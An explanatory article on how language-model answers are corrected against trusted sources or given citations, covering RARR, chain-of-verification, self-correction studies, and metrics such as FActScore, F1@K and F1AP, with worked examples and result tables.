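# Rewriting Language-Model Answers Against Trusted Sources, Compared with Citing Those Sources

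## How correcting an answer differs from citing a source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is true. Researchers call a plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's evidence does not support it. Two remedies work on the answer itself. Post-hoc rewriting checks a finished answer against a trusted source, meaning a document or collection that the system treats as correct, and changes whatever conflicts with it. Attribution links a statement to a source that supports it, without changing the wording. The link shown to the reader is called a citation. Rewriting is meant to correct the text before anyone reads it, while attribution is meant to help readers judge it for themselves.

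### One error, two repairs

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches the web and edits a draft to agree with what it finds. A worked example in the system's instructions shows how this differs from citing a source. According to the draft in the example, the nose alternates between nostrils to prevent a buildup of mucus, and "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." A search finds an article from the science news site Live Science that gives an average of about two hours.

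A rewriting system changes the sentence to "When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours" and leaves the rest of the passage as it was. Unless the system also shows its evidence, the reader cannot tell that the original gave a different figure.

A citing system returns the original sentence, including the 45-minute figure, with a link to the article. Readers who follow the link find the two-hour figure and can discard the claim, but those who don't are left with an error that now has a reference attached. Strictly, a link to an article that contradicts the sentence is a failed attribution, and a careful system would withhold it. Readers can learn something from a missing link too, though less. A system can also correct an answer and cite sources for it. The one that Gao and colleagues built returns the revised passage with a short list of evidence.

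### From answer to claims, evidence, verdict and edit

Most rewriting systems follow the same loop, and a system that adds citations to a finished answer needs much of it too. The system first splits the answer into claims, short statements of one fact each. The nose passage contains four: airflow alternates between the nostrils; during sleep it switches every 45 minutes; the switching prevents a buildup of mucus; the name for this is the nasal cycle. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the system may have to add missing context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply until it is rewritten as something like "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out".

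Next the system looks for evidence, on the open web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A checker, which may be a language model or a smaller program, compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. An editor, usually a language model, then rewrites any claims that failed and fits them back into the answer. The editor should change little else. Preservation measures how much of the original meaning and wording survives. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides the same work into eight steps, including one that identifies statements that don't need checking, such as opinions.

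### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators sort 185,445 claims, made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". Later work keeps these three verdicts under varying names. A claim is supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and undetermined if the evidence does not settle it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also tie each verdict to a date, because a claim such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true one January and false by the next.

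The mucus claim in the nose passage is a fair example of an undetermined claim, one that the source neither supports nor rules out. Live Science quotes a doctor who thinks nobody is sure why the cycle occurs, and who mentions a popular theory that it keeps each side from drying out. A strict checker might still object that the draft states as fact what the article presents as an open question.

An "unsupported" claim may be contradicted by the evidence, or it may be undetermined, meaning the evidence could not settle it either way. Undetermined claims can be much more common. Niwa and colleagues took 1,913 claims from answers that older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Professional annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 contradicted and 559 undetermined; the rest, such as opinions, made no factual claim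 to check. About seven in ten of the 809 unsupported claims were therefore undetermined. The annotators had pages to consult for all but two of the 1,913 claims, so empty searches do not explain this result.

A checker that treats missing evidence as contradiction will label far too many claims false. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, therefore instructs its checker never to do so. If a claim says a company was founded in 1850, only a positive statement that conflicts with it, such as a founding date of 1920, counts as a contradiction. The checker's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) make a finer distinction. If the claim gives this year's figure and the evidence has only last year's, the mismatch alone doesn't refute the claim, but two different dates for the same birth can contradict each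 other.

The rule about silence is a good default, but it has exceptions. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and found a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page didn't mention the film, and the film's page didn't mention her. They reasonably classed this as a contradiction, since Wikipedia should have mentioned the role if it were real.

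When evidence contradicts a claim, it usually also supplies the correction, so an editor can replace, for example, "45 minutes" with "two hours." If the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true, the editor has no replacement and has to keep the claim, soften it or delete it. Deleting it may remove true information.

### Truth, agreement with a source, and attribution

A supported claim may still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, pairs a question about who holds an office today with a passage that names the previous holder. The passage supports the previous holder's name but not the current holder's, which is the true answer. If the question is instead who held the office according to the document, the previous holder's name is correct.

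An outdated source can cause rewriting to introduce an error. Suppose the model had answered with the new name, and the system treated the old passage as its trusted source. The checker would find a conflict and the editor would replace the right answer with a wrong one, even though every part of the system worked as designed. A correction harm is an error that the rewriting itself introduces.

Attribution has a narrower test. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement, interpreted as of a given time. The test allows some inference. For example, a source that gives Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and a release date in November 1968 is enough to attribute a statement of his age at the release. The test deliberately does not assess whether s is true, and Rashkin and colleagues leave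 the quality of the source to a separate measure. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that "attribution does not entail correctness". The test also does not show that the source influenced the answer, which is called citation faithfulness.

The corrected nose sentence is an example of this. The two-hour figure in Live Science comes from *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (2016), in which Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues recorded the airflow of 33 people over 24 hours. One nostril stayed dominant for an average of about 2.0 hours while people were awake and about 4.5 hours while they slept. The article gives no separate figure for sleep, so the rewritten sentence, which is about sleep, matches the article but gives less than half the study's figure. It is still closer than 45 minutes was. But it might not even pass a strict "according to" test, since Rashkin and colleagues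 told their annotators to reject statements that leave out important context or change slight details.

### Factual precision, and how deleting claims raises it

To compare systems, researchers need a number for a whole answer. The usual one is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the chosen source supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Min and colleagues' metric, FActScore, averages this fraction over the prompts a model answers, excluding those it declines. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3% in 2023. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same calculation and restates its assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself.

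The assumption that all claims carry equal weight is probably the weakest. In the Japanese data of Niwa and colleagues, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, but an error in one of those lowers the score no more than an error in a side remark. The score also depends heavily on the source used for checking. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same model-written biographies first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that answered at length, switching to Wikipedia lowered factual precision by about twenty points.

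A system can also raise factual precision, the fraction of claims that are supported, without correcting anything. An answer with six supported claims, two contradicted and two undetermined has a factual precision of 60%. Correcting the two contradicted claims raises it to 80%. Deleting all four unsupported claims raises it to 100%, and so does deleting everything except one supported claim.

Amatya and colleagues therefore also report recall at a fixed budget K, where K is the number of supported facts that an answer of reasonable length should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 100%. F1@K is the harmonic mean of factual precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. With K set to 8, the example gives the following results.

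| Version of the answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Recall at 8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| After correcting the two contradicted claims | 10 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| After deleting the four unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| After deleting all but one supported claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 13% | 22% |

The last row is more realistic than it may seem. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods for improving factuality. On biographies, the model with the highest factual precision, 37.4%, wrote replies so brief that they averaged 0.4 supported claims. The untrained model scored 35.1% with 12 supported claims per reply. The brief model had the lowest F1@K. Choosing a different K can change that score by more than ten points, so it is useful to report the number of supported claims alongside any percentage.

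### When the checker is wrong

All these figures depend on the checker's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Two other measures describe how well a checker finds false claims. Its precision, which is different from factual precision, is the share of the claims it flags that are actually false. Its recall is the share of all false claims that it flags.

Suppose an answer has 100 claims and 20 of them are false. The checker flags 30 claims, of which 16 are false. Its precision is 16 ÷ 30, or 53%, and its recall is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. It has missed four false claims and wrongly flagged 14 true ones. Neither precision nor recall means much alone, since a checker that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 20%.

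Human audits suggest that a checker's rejections need closer review than its acceptances. Two of the researchers on the Amatya study labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. These figures are for one checker and one sample.

Two checkers can also disagree widely on the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI-written answers in Reddit's search, ran two checkers on 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The audit treats neither checker as authoritative, and the true rate remains unknown.

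The same checking mistake can have different consequences in rewriting and citing systems. If a rewriting system wrongly flags a true claim, the editor may change it, and the reader then never sees the correct version. If a citing system makes that mistake, the sentence loses its link but keeps its wording. Accepting a false claim does harm in both systems, because the rewriting system presents it as checked text and the citing system gives it a reference.

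## Chain-of-verification has a model question its own draft

Chain-of-verification has a language model check its draft against what it learned in training, whereas most rewriting systems check a draft against a trusted source. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions about its own claims, answer those questions and then revise the draft. The model looks nothing up at any stage, so the method can fix an error only if the same model gives a better answer when asked in a different way.

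### Four steps, one model

The standard example is a request to name some politicians born in New York, which ChatGPT got wrong.

1. The model drafts an answer as usual. Its list opens with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and plans questions that could expose mistakes, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
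4. It reads the draft again together with these answers and writes the final version. Clinton and Bloomberg are gone, and the list now opens with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The same model performs all four steps, each with a prompt that includes a few worked examples. The prompt for the last step introduces the answers with the words "From another source", although the model wrote them itself. This wording encourages the model to treat the answers as independent evidence and to keep only what agrees with them.

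### What the model can see while it answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the method, which differ mainly in what text the model's prompt contains during the third step.

| Version | What the model sees while answering a question | When it compares the answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | While rewriting |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | While rewriting |
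| Factored | One question, without the draft | While rewriting |
| Factor and revise | One question, without the draft | In a separate prompt for each question, before rewriting |

Hiding the draft matters because a language model continues the text it is given. If that text already lists Clinton among the politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to repeat the error when it checks the claim. The factored version also stops one answer from influencing the next. It needs many more prompts, though they can run at the same time.

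Later experiments support the idea that models overlook errors in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models failed to correct a mistake in their own output but corrected the same mistake when it came from someone else, and reported a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the single word "Wait" after the output cut the rate by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of these mistakes but didn't. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) likewise found that having a model review its output helped when the review took place in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation.

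*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no clear evidence that models resist corrections to their own work. Four models each decided whether to accept a fix already known to be good. They rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, while models that had not written those drafts rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The drafts were exercises in following instructions, so the result may not apply to factual corrections. Still, it suggests that models have much more trouble finding an error while the draft is in view than accepting a correction.

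The factor-and-revise version adds an explicit comparison, in which the model labels each fact in the draft as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with the new answer. There is no label for "undetermined". A model asked for a birthplace will usually name one, whereas a search can return nothing.

The comparison can also go wrong when every date is right. In an illustration from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft mentions the 1845 annexation of Texas by the United States. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model's answer is 1836, and the comparison is supposed to report an inconsistency. Both dates are correct, but they belong to different events, so an editor that acted on the verdict would damage a true sentence.

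### Why open questions work better than yes/no questions

Even when the model can't see the draft, a verification question can reveal the draft's claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, and it correctly answered July 29, 1957. When they asked whether he was born on July 27, it answered yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then in the same reply named the Washington hospital where he was born. The model tends to agree with the claim contained in a yes/no question, whereas an open question makes it produce the fact itself.

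Open questions did slightly better than yes/no questions when Dhuliawala and colleagues tested both on 55 requests for lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. When the model answered each question separately, precision, here the share of listed entries that are correct, was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. With the joint version, both kinds scored 0.15. That fits the explanation, since a leading question reveals nothing new to a model that can already see the draft. But with only 55 requests, a gap of 0.03 could easily be noise.

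### Results with Llama 65B

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in early 2023. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared its ordinary answers with those it gave after chain-of-verification, so any gain came from the procedure, not a better model.

On 56 list questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the best version of chain-of-verification raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong entries fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, and correct entries fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct entries relatively small, which is true compared with the number of wrong entries removed. Still, the model lost more than a third of its correct entries, and the average list shrank from about three and a half names to about one.

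The result is more encouraging on MultiSpanQA, a test of 418 questions that each have several short answers, such as the question of who invented the first printing press and in what year. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the model gave more right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues used FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. It rose from 55.9 to 71.4, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough count of the facts on each side:

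- before: 16.6 × 0.559 ≈ 9.3 supported, leaving about 7.3 unsupported
- after: 12.3 × 0.714 ≈ 8.8 supported, leaving about 3.5 unsupported

The counts are approximate because FActScore averages over biographies, which differ in length. The same calculation for the other versions gives this comparison.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
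| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft accounts for only about three points of the gain. The explicit comparison adds nearly eight and keeps supported facts that the simpler versions lose. The best version makes a good trade-off, removing about half of the unsupported facts while losing about half a supported fact per biography.

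But some of the removed claims may have been true. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies written by newer models against both the web and Wikipedia, Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

The biographies also show the limits of a model's memory. A model cannot recover a fact it never learned by questioning its own draft. Perplexity, a commercial system that searches the web, scored 61.6, below the best version of chain-of-verification. But its biographies averaged 40.8 facts, of which about 25 were supported, and it remained more accurate about the most obscure facts.

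### Is a single question easier to answer?

The method assumes that a model which gets a fact wrong in a long answer will often get it right when asked about that fact alone. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on the Wikidata lists. Only about 17% of the entries in the model's lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

Those two figures nearly predict the final result. If the model is right 70% of the time about correct and wrong entries alike, it would keep 70% of the 0.59 correct entries (0.41) and at most 30% of the 2.95 wrong ones (0.89), for a precision of about 0.32. The observed figures were 0.38 correct entries, 0.68 wrong ones and a precision of 0.36. Wrong entries fell further than estimated, perhaps because the model removes a name even when it gets the birthplace wrong, unless its wrong answer happens to be the requested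 city.

The comparison makes the assumption look better supported than it is, because the two tasks differ in more than length. "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" requires the model to go from a city to people, while "Where was this person born?" requires one fact that almost any biography states near the top. Much of the jump from 17% to 70% probably comes from turning the question around. The advantage is likely to be smaller when the check question is as hard as the original, as with an obscure date in a biography.

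### When a second look overturns right answers

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without new evidence. Chain-of-verification is a structured form of it. Most studies test a simpler form, in which the model sees its first answer and reconsiders it. The 2026 results are mixed, and much of what happens is not visible in the average accuracy.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed individual answers from 29 open models through one round of revision. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) but changed 159 of its 2,921 right answers (5.4%) to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell despite the lower error rate on right answers because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

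Zhang expresses this as a formula. If A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy, A, is below R ÷ (R + H). Llama-3.1-70B began at 89% on BoolQ, above its limit of about 87%.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-verification on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three sets of difficult questions. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. RARR, the system from Gao and colleagues that edits against web evidence, corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. If those rates held at every level of accuracy, then by the formula, chain-of-verification would stop raising accuracy once a model was right about 84% of the time, and RARR at about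 91%. The rates surely vary, but outside evidence seems to keep helping at higher levels of accuracy. Tie and colleagues also found only marginal gains for models trained to reason at length, which already do some checking before they answer.

Self-correction works well on some tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models on logic puzzles of this kind, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, have no such easy check. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of them but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain of about one point. Facts about the world are more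 like the exam questions than the puzzles, because you can't tell from the sentence "Bloomberg was born in New York" alone that it is false.

Revision can also replace one error with another. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied cases where a model changed its answer to a mathematics or science question, either after reviewing its own work or after a debate between copies of the model. The new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. When it was wrong, it had usually replaced a different wrong answer, and very rarely a right one. BoolQ cannot show this effect because each yes/no question has only one wrong answer. In a biography, though, a model may correctly doubt a date and then replace it with another false one. The models in the study were mostly from 2025 or earlier and worked without extended reasoning,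 so current models may do better.

Pushing a model to revise does not help either. Zhang gave eleven models five versions of the instruction, from strongly encouraging them to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy on BoolQ fell under all five, though least with a neutral request to double-check. More forceful instructions to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

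A more promising approach is to decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained a small program to make that decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% when the program chose which answers to revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show whether the program's training and test questions were always separate.

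### Who should do the reviewing

Chain-of-verification uses the same model to write, check and revise an answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the answering model fixed and changed the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each attempt with a written critique, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

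When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. The final score was 58, a gain that could be due to chance. The score rose to 64 when the reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which caught only 56% of the wrong solutions but rejected just one right one. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, rejected two solutions as a reviewer and changed no final answers.

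Self-review raised 18 false alarms, but Gemini ignored 15 of them and returned the same answer. In the other three cases, it followed the critique and changed a right answer to a wrong one. An editor that followed its checker's critiques more often would have done worse. Systems that rewrite every claim their checker rejects can't ignore false alarms in this way.

The experiment is small, and the difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which makes the model look a little more careful than it was. Tanveer tested only one model at each level, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a more capable reviewer from the benefit of a different one.

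Self-review sometimes helps even strong models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that it helped GPT-5.5 with programming tasks but not Claude Opus 4.7. Before any review, Claude averaged 86 seconds per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 39, so Claude had probably already caught most of the errors a review could find.

### Adding retrieval to the checks

Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested letting the model look up the answers to its check questions. This is a simple change because the questions already work as search queries. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes such a design for engineering documents. The system answers each check question from retrieved standards and design files, searches again if its confidence is low, and, unlike the original method, tells the user which claims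 it still cannot verify.

An early test showed that retrieval helped, but not enough. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the factor-and-revise version on two sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without retrieved passages. The test used LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers, and scored the answers with a form of F1@K, so a short answer loses points for what it leaves out.

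| Method | LongFact, 70B model | Biographies, 70B model | LongFact, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 37.1 | 63.1 | 28.9 |
| Chain-of-verification | 63.8 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 25.1 |
| Chain-of-verification with retrieval | 67.4 | 38.2 | 53.5 | 29.1 |
| Retrieved passages before drafting | 72.7 | 43.8 | 65.9 | 41.4 |

Retrieval improved chain-of-verification in every column, but giving the model the passages before it wrote anything worked even better. Chen and colleagues explain that chain-of-verification often shortened the answers, which kept precision high but lowered recall. Their choice of K, the number of correct facts needed for full recall, makes this penalty severe. They set it at 43 for biographies, so a biography of 12 facts with no errors, about the length that Llama 65B produced in 2023, would have a recall of only 28%. The earlier success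 would have looked much less impressive by this measure.

The best results came from a system that Chen and colleagues built to check facts during writing. It pauses to test the newest sentence and, if the sentence is wrong, deletes it and rewrites it with the correct fact available. An early error therefore has less chance to affect the rest of the answer. With the 70B model, the system scored 75.9 on LongFact and 49.7 on biographies.

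Evidence also supplies the correct replacement for an error, which a warning alone does not. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared checking values against a database with checking whether a model's repeated answers agreed. Adding the second check raised the share of wrong formation energies caught from 19% to about 95%. But when the model was warned without being given the correct value, only 46% of its regenerated values were right, because it often produced another number it had never learned. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar problem with a checker that could not see the source material. Revising on its advice made the output worse on two of three text collections and made no clear difference on the third.

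*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search while they work, notes that a checker that relies on retrieval cannot correct a claim if the collection it searches lacks the relevant fact. A system that must cite a source for every claim may also cite irrelevant evidence. Drafting an answer and then checking it roughly doubles the wait.

For a strong current model, retrieval may help mainly by showing when to withhold a verdict. *MedSNIP* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a checker of medical claims and found nearly the same F1 score from memory (0.491) as with retrieved evidence (0.497). But retrieval made it possible to discard low-confidence verdicts. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 0.90 raised the score to 0.552 and left 39% of the material without a verdict.

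## RARR searches the web and edits the draft to agree

RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) edits a draft only where evidence from the web disagrees with it. The evidence matters because a model told only that its answer is wrong often gives another wrong answer. RARR works on finished passages from any language model and returns the edited text with an attribution report of up to five excerpts from web pages. Gao and colleagues measured how well the excerpts supported each passage before and after editing, so their results show how much editing adds to citation alone.

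### From draft to attribution report

Most of RARR consists of prompts for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, including the one about nostrils, and PaLM continues the pattern for a new passage. One test passage was about India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed government employees' pay. The draft gave the right chairman and founding year, 2014, but dated the commission's report to 2016.

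1. PaLM writes search questions that should cover everything in the passage that needs checking. It does this three times and RARR pools the results, since a single attempt may miss something. A suitable question here would be "When did the commission submit its report?"
2. For each question, RARR fetches five pages through Google Search and cuts them into overlapping excerpts of four sentences. A smaller model scores each excerpt for relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the best one. In this case it dates the report to November 19, 2015.
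3. PaLM works out which answer the passage implies (2016) and which the excerpt implies (2015), then judges whether they agree. If they do, the passage stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. Here it replaces 2016 with 2015.
5. RARR discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. Edits that large tend to copy the excerpt and lose the draft. This one changes a single character, so it stands.
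6. After the last question, RARR picks at most five excerpts for the report.

RARR handles the questions one at a time and runs each check on the passage as edited so far. If two articles disagree, a later edit can undo an earlier one.

To choose the excerpts for the report, RARR compares every possible set of up to five:

coverage of a set = the sum, over all questions, of the relevance score of the set's best excerpt for that question

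An excerpt that answers two questions well leaves room in the report for another. Gao and colleagues inspected 30 examples and found that five excerpts were enough to support a whole passage. But the formula selects excerpts for relevance, so the report can include one that doesn't support the final text.

### When a source supports a sentence

RARR aims to meet the standard behind the "according to" test, which Rashkin and colleagues call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The statement must pass the test, and the system must identify the parts of a collection that support it, such as particular paragraphs of Wikipedia. Evaluators choose how confident a reader must be that the statement passes.

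Whether sources support a claim can depend on what the reader already knows. Three films' running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes can support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, as long as the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

Gao and colleagues had annotators apply the test sentence by sentence. A sentence scores 1 if at least one excerpt supports all of it, and 0 otherwise:

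attribution = the average score of the sentences in the passage

The pay commission draft scored 50% because its second sentence had one wrong year and so received no credit. After the edit, the draft scored 100%. A sentence also receives no credit if the evidence lacks one of its details. For example, an excerpt about the South Carolina women's basketball team winning its first national championship does not support the claim that the team won in 2017, because the excerpt gives no year.

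### Why attribution needs a second measure

An editor could score 100% for attribution by discarding the draft and returning any document it had retrieved, since every document supports itself. Less obviously, it could keep the draft's subject but change the point. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) gives the example of the claim "France is in South America". The evidence would support changing this to "France is a republic", but the reader needs the correction "France is in Europe".

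Gao and colleagues therefore also score preservation, in two parts. First, annotators compare the intent of the two versions, meaning the kind and amount of information they contain, and ignore differences in factual detail. Two passages about how Britain pays for its health service count as very similar even if one gives a budget of £176.5 billion and the other £118 billion. Intent scores 1 if the revision preserves it completely and 0 otherwise. The second part measures changes in wording using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

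wording = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the original), or 0 if that is negative

preservation = intent × wording

F1AP = 2 × attribution × preservation ÷ (attribution + preservation)

F1AP is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation. An editor that replaces the draft with an unrelated document scores 0 on preservation and therefore 0 on F1AP, no matter how high its attribution is.

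### RARR against two other editors

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems that also search and revise. One of them, EFEC, from Thorne and Vlachos, is a small model trained on single-sentence claims from the FEVER collection. The researchers gave it the same web excerpts as RARR. Perhaps because of its training, EFEC often condensed a whole passage into one sentence. Its version of the pay commission passage mentions only that the commission dates from 2014. That sentence is fully supported by the evidence but omits the chairman and the report.

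The other system is LaMDA, a Google chat model that drafts a reply, searches, and then writes a new reply. In an example from *LaMDA* (2022), the model first writes that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró. Its searches find no support for this, so it replaces the claim with a mention of her practice of Japanese flower arrangement and a link. The new reply works in a conversation, but it doesn't correct the draft. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that LaMDA was never meant to preserve a draft, so its low preservation scores are unsurprising.

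The tests used 150 answers to factual questions (Natural Questions), 150 chains of reasoning that lead to a yes or no (StrategyQA), and 150 replies in a conversation (QReCC). All scores are percentages from human annotators, except for the character count used to measure preservation.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | F1AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
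| Natural Questions | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

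On Natural Questions, EFEC ended with better attribution than RARR but lost most of the original:

- RARR: 2 × 43.4 × 83.1 ÷ (43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0
- EFEC: 2 × 48.3 × 10.4 ÷ (48.3 + 10.4) = 17.1

RARR fully preserved the intent of 90% of these passages, and EFEC of 16%.

A pure citing system, which attaches the report and leaves the draft unchanged, provides a baseline for these scores. Its preservation would be 100% and its attribution would be the "before" figure. With RARR's excerpts, its F1AP would be 52.3 on Natural Questions, a little below RARR's and three times EFEC's. It would be 39.4 on StrategyQA and 23.3 on QReCC. Editing therefore helped most in QReCC's conversations, where few of the draft's sentences had support to begin with. On Natural Questions, most of the attribution in RARR's output came from finding sources for sentences that needed no change.

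Even after editing, more than half of the sentences in the Natural Questions passages lacked full support. The passages did not need drastic rewriting to be fully supported. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of them by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%, for an F1AP of 93.6.

How to weigh attribution against preservation depends on the use. In a chat, many different replies may be acceptable, so a system can give up more of the draft. The preservation score penalises the loss of a false statement as much as the loss of a true one, so a draft that is wrong throughout cannot score well once repaired. Huang, who compares RARR and EFEC in a 2026 review, recommends reporting how many claims gained support and whether the supported substance of the original survived. These measures would not penalise the removal of false statements.

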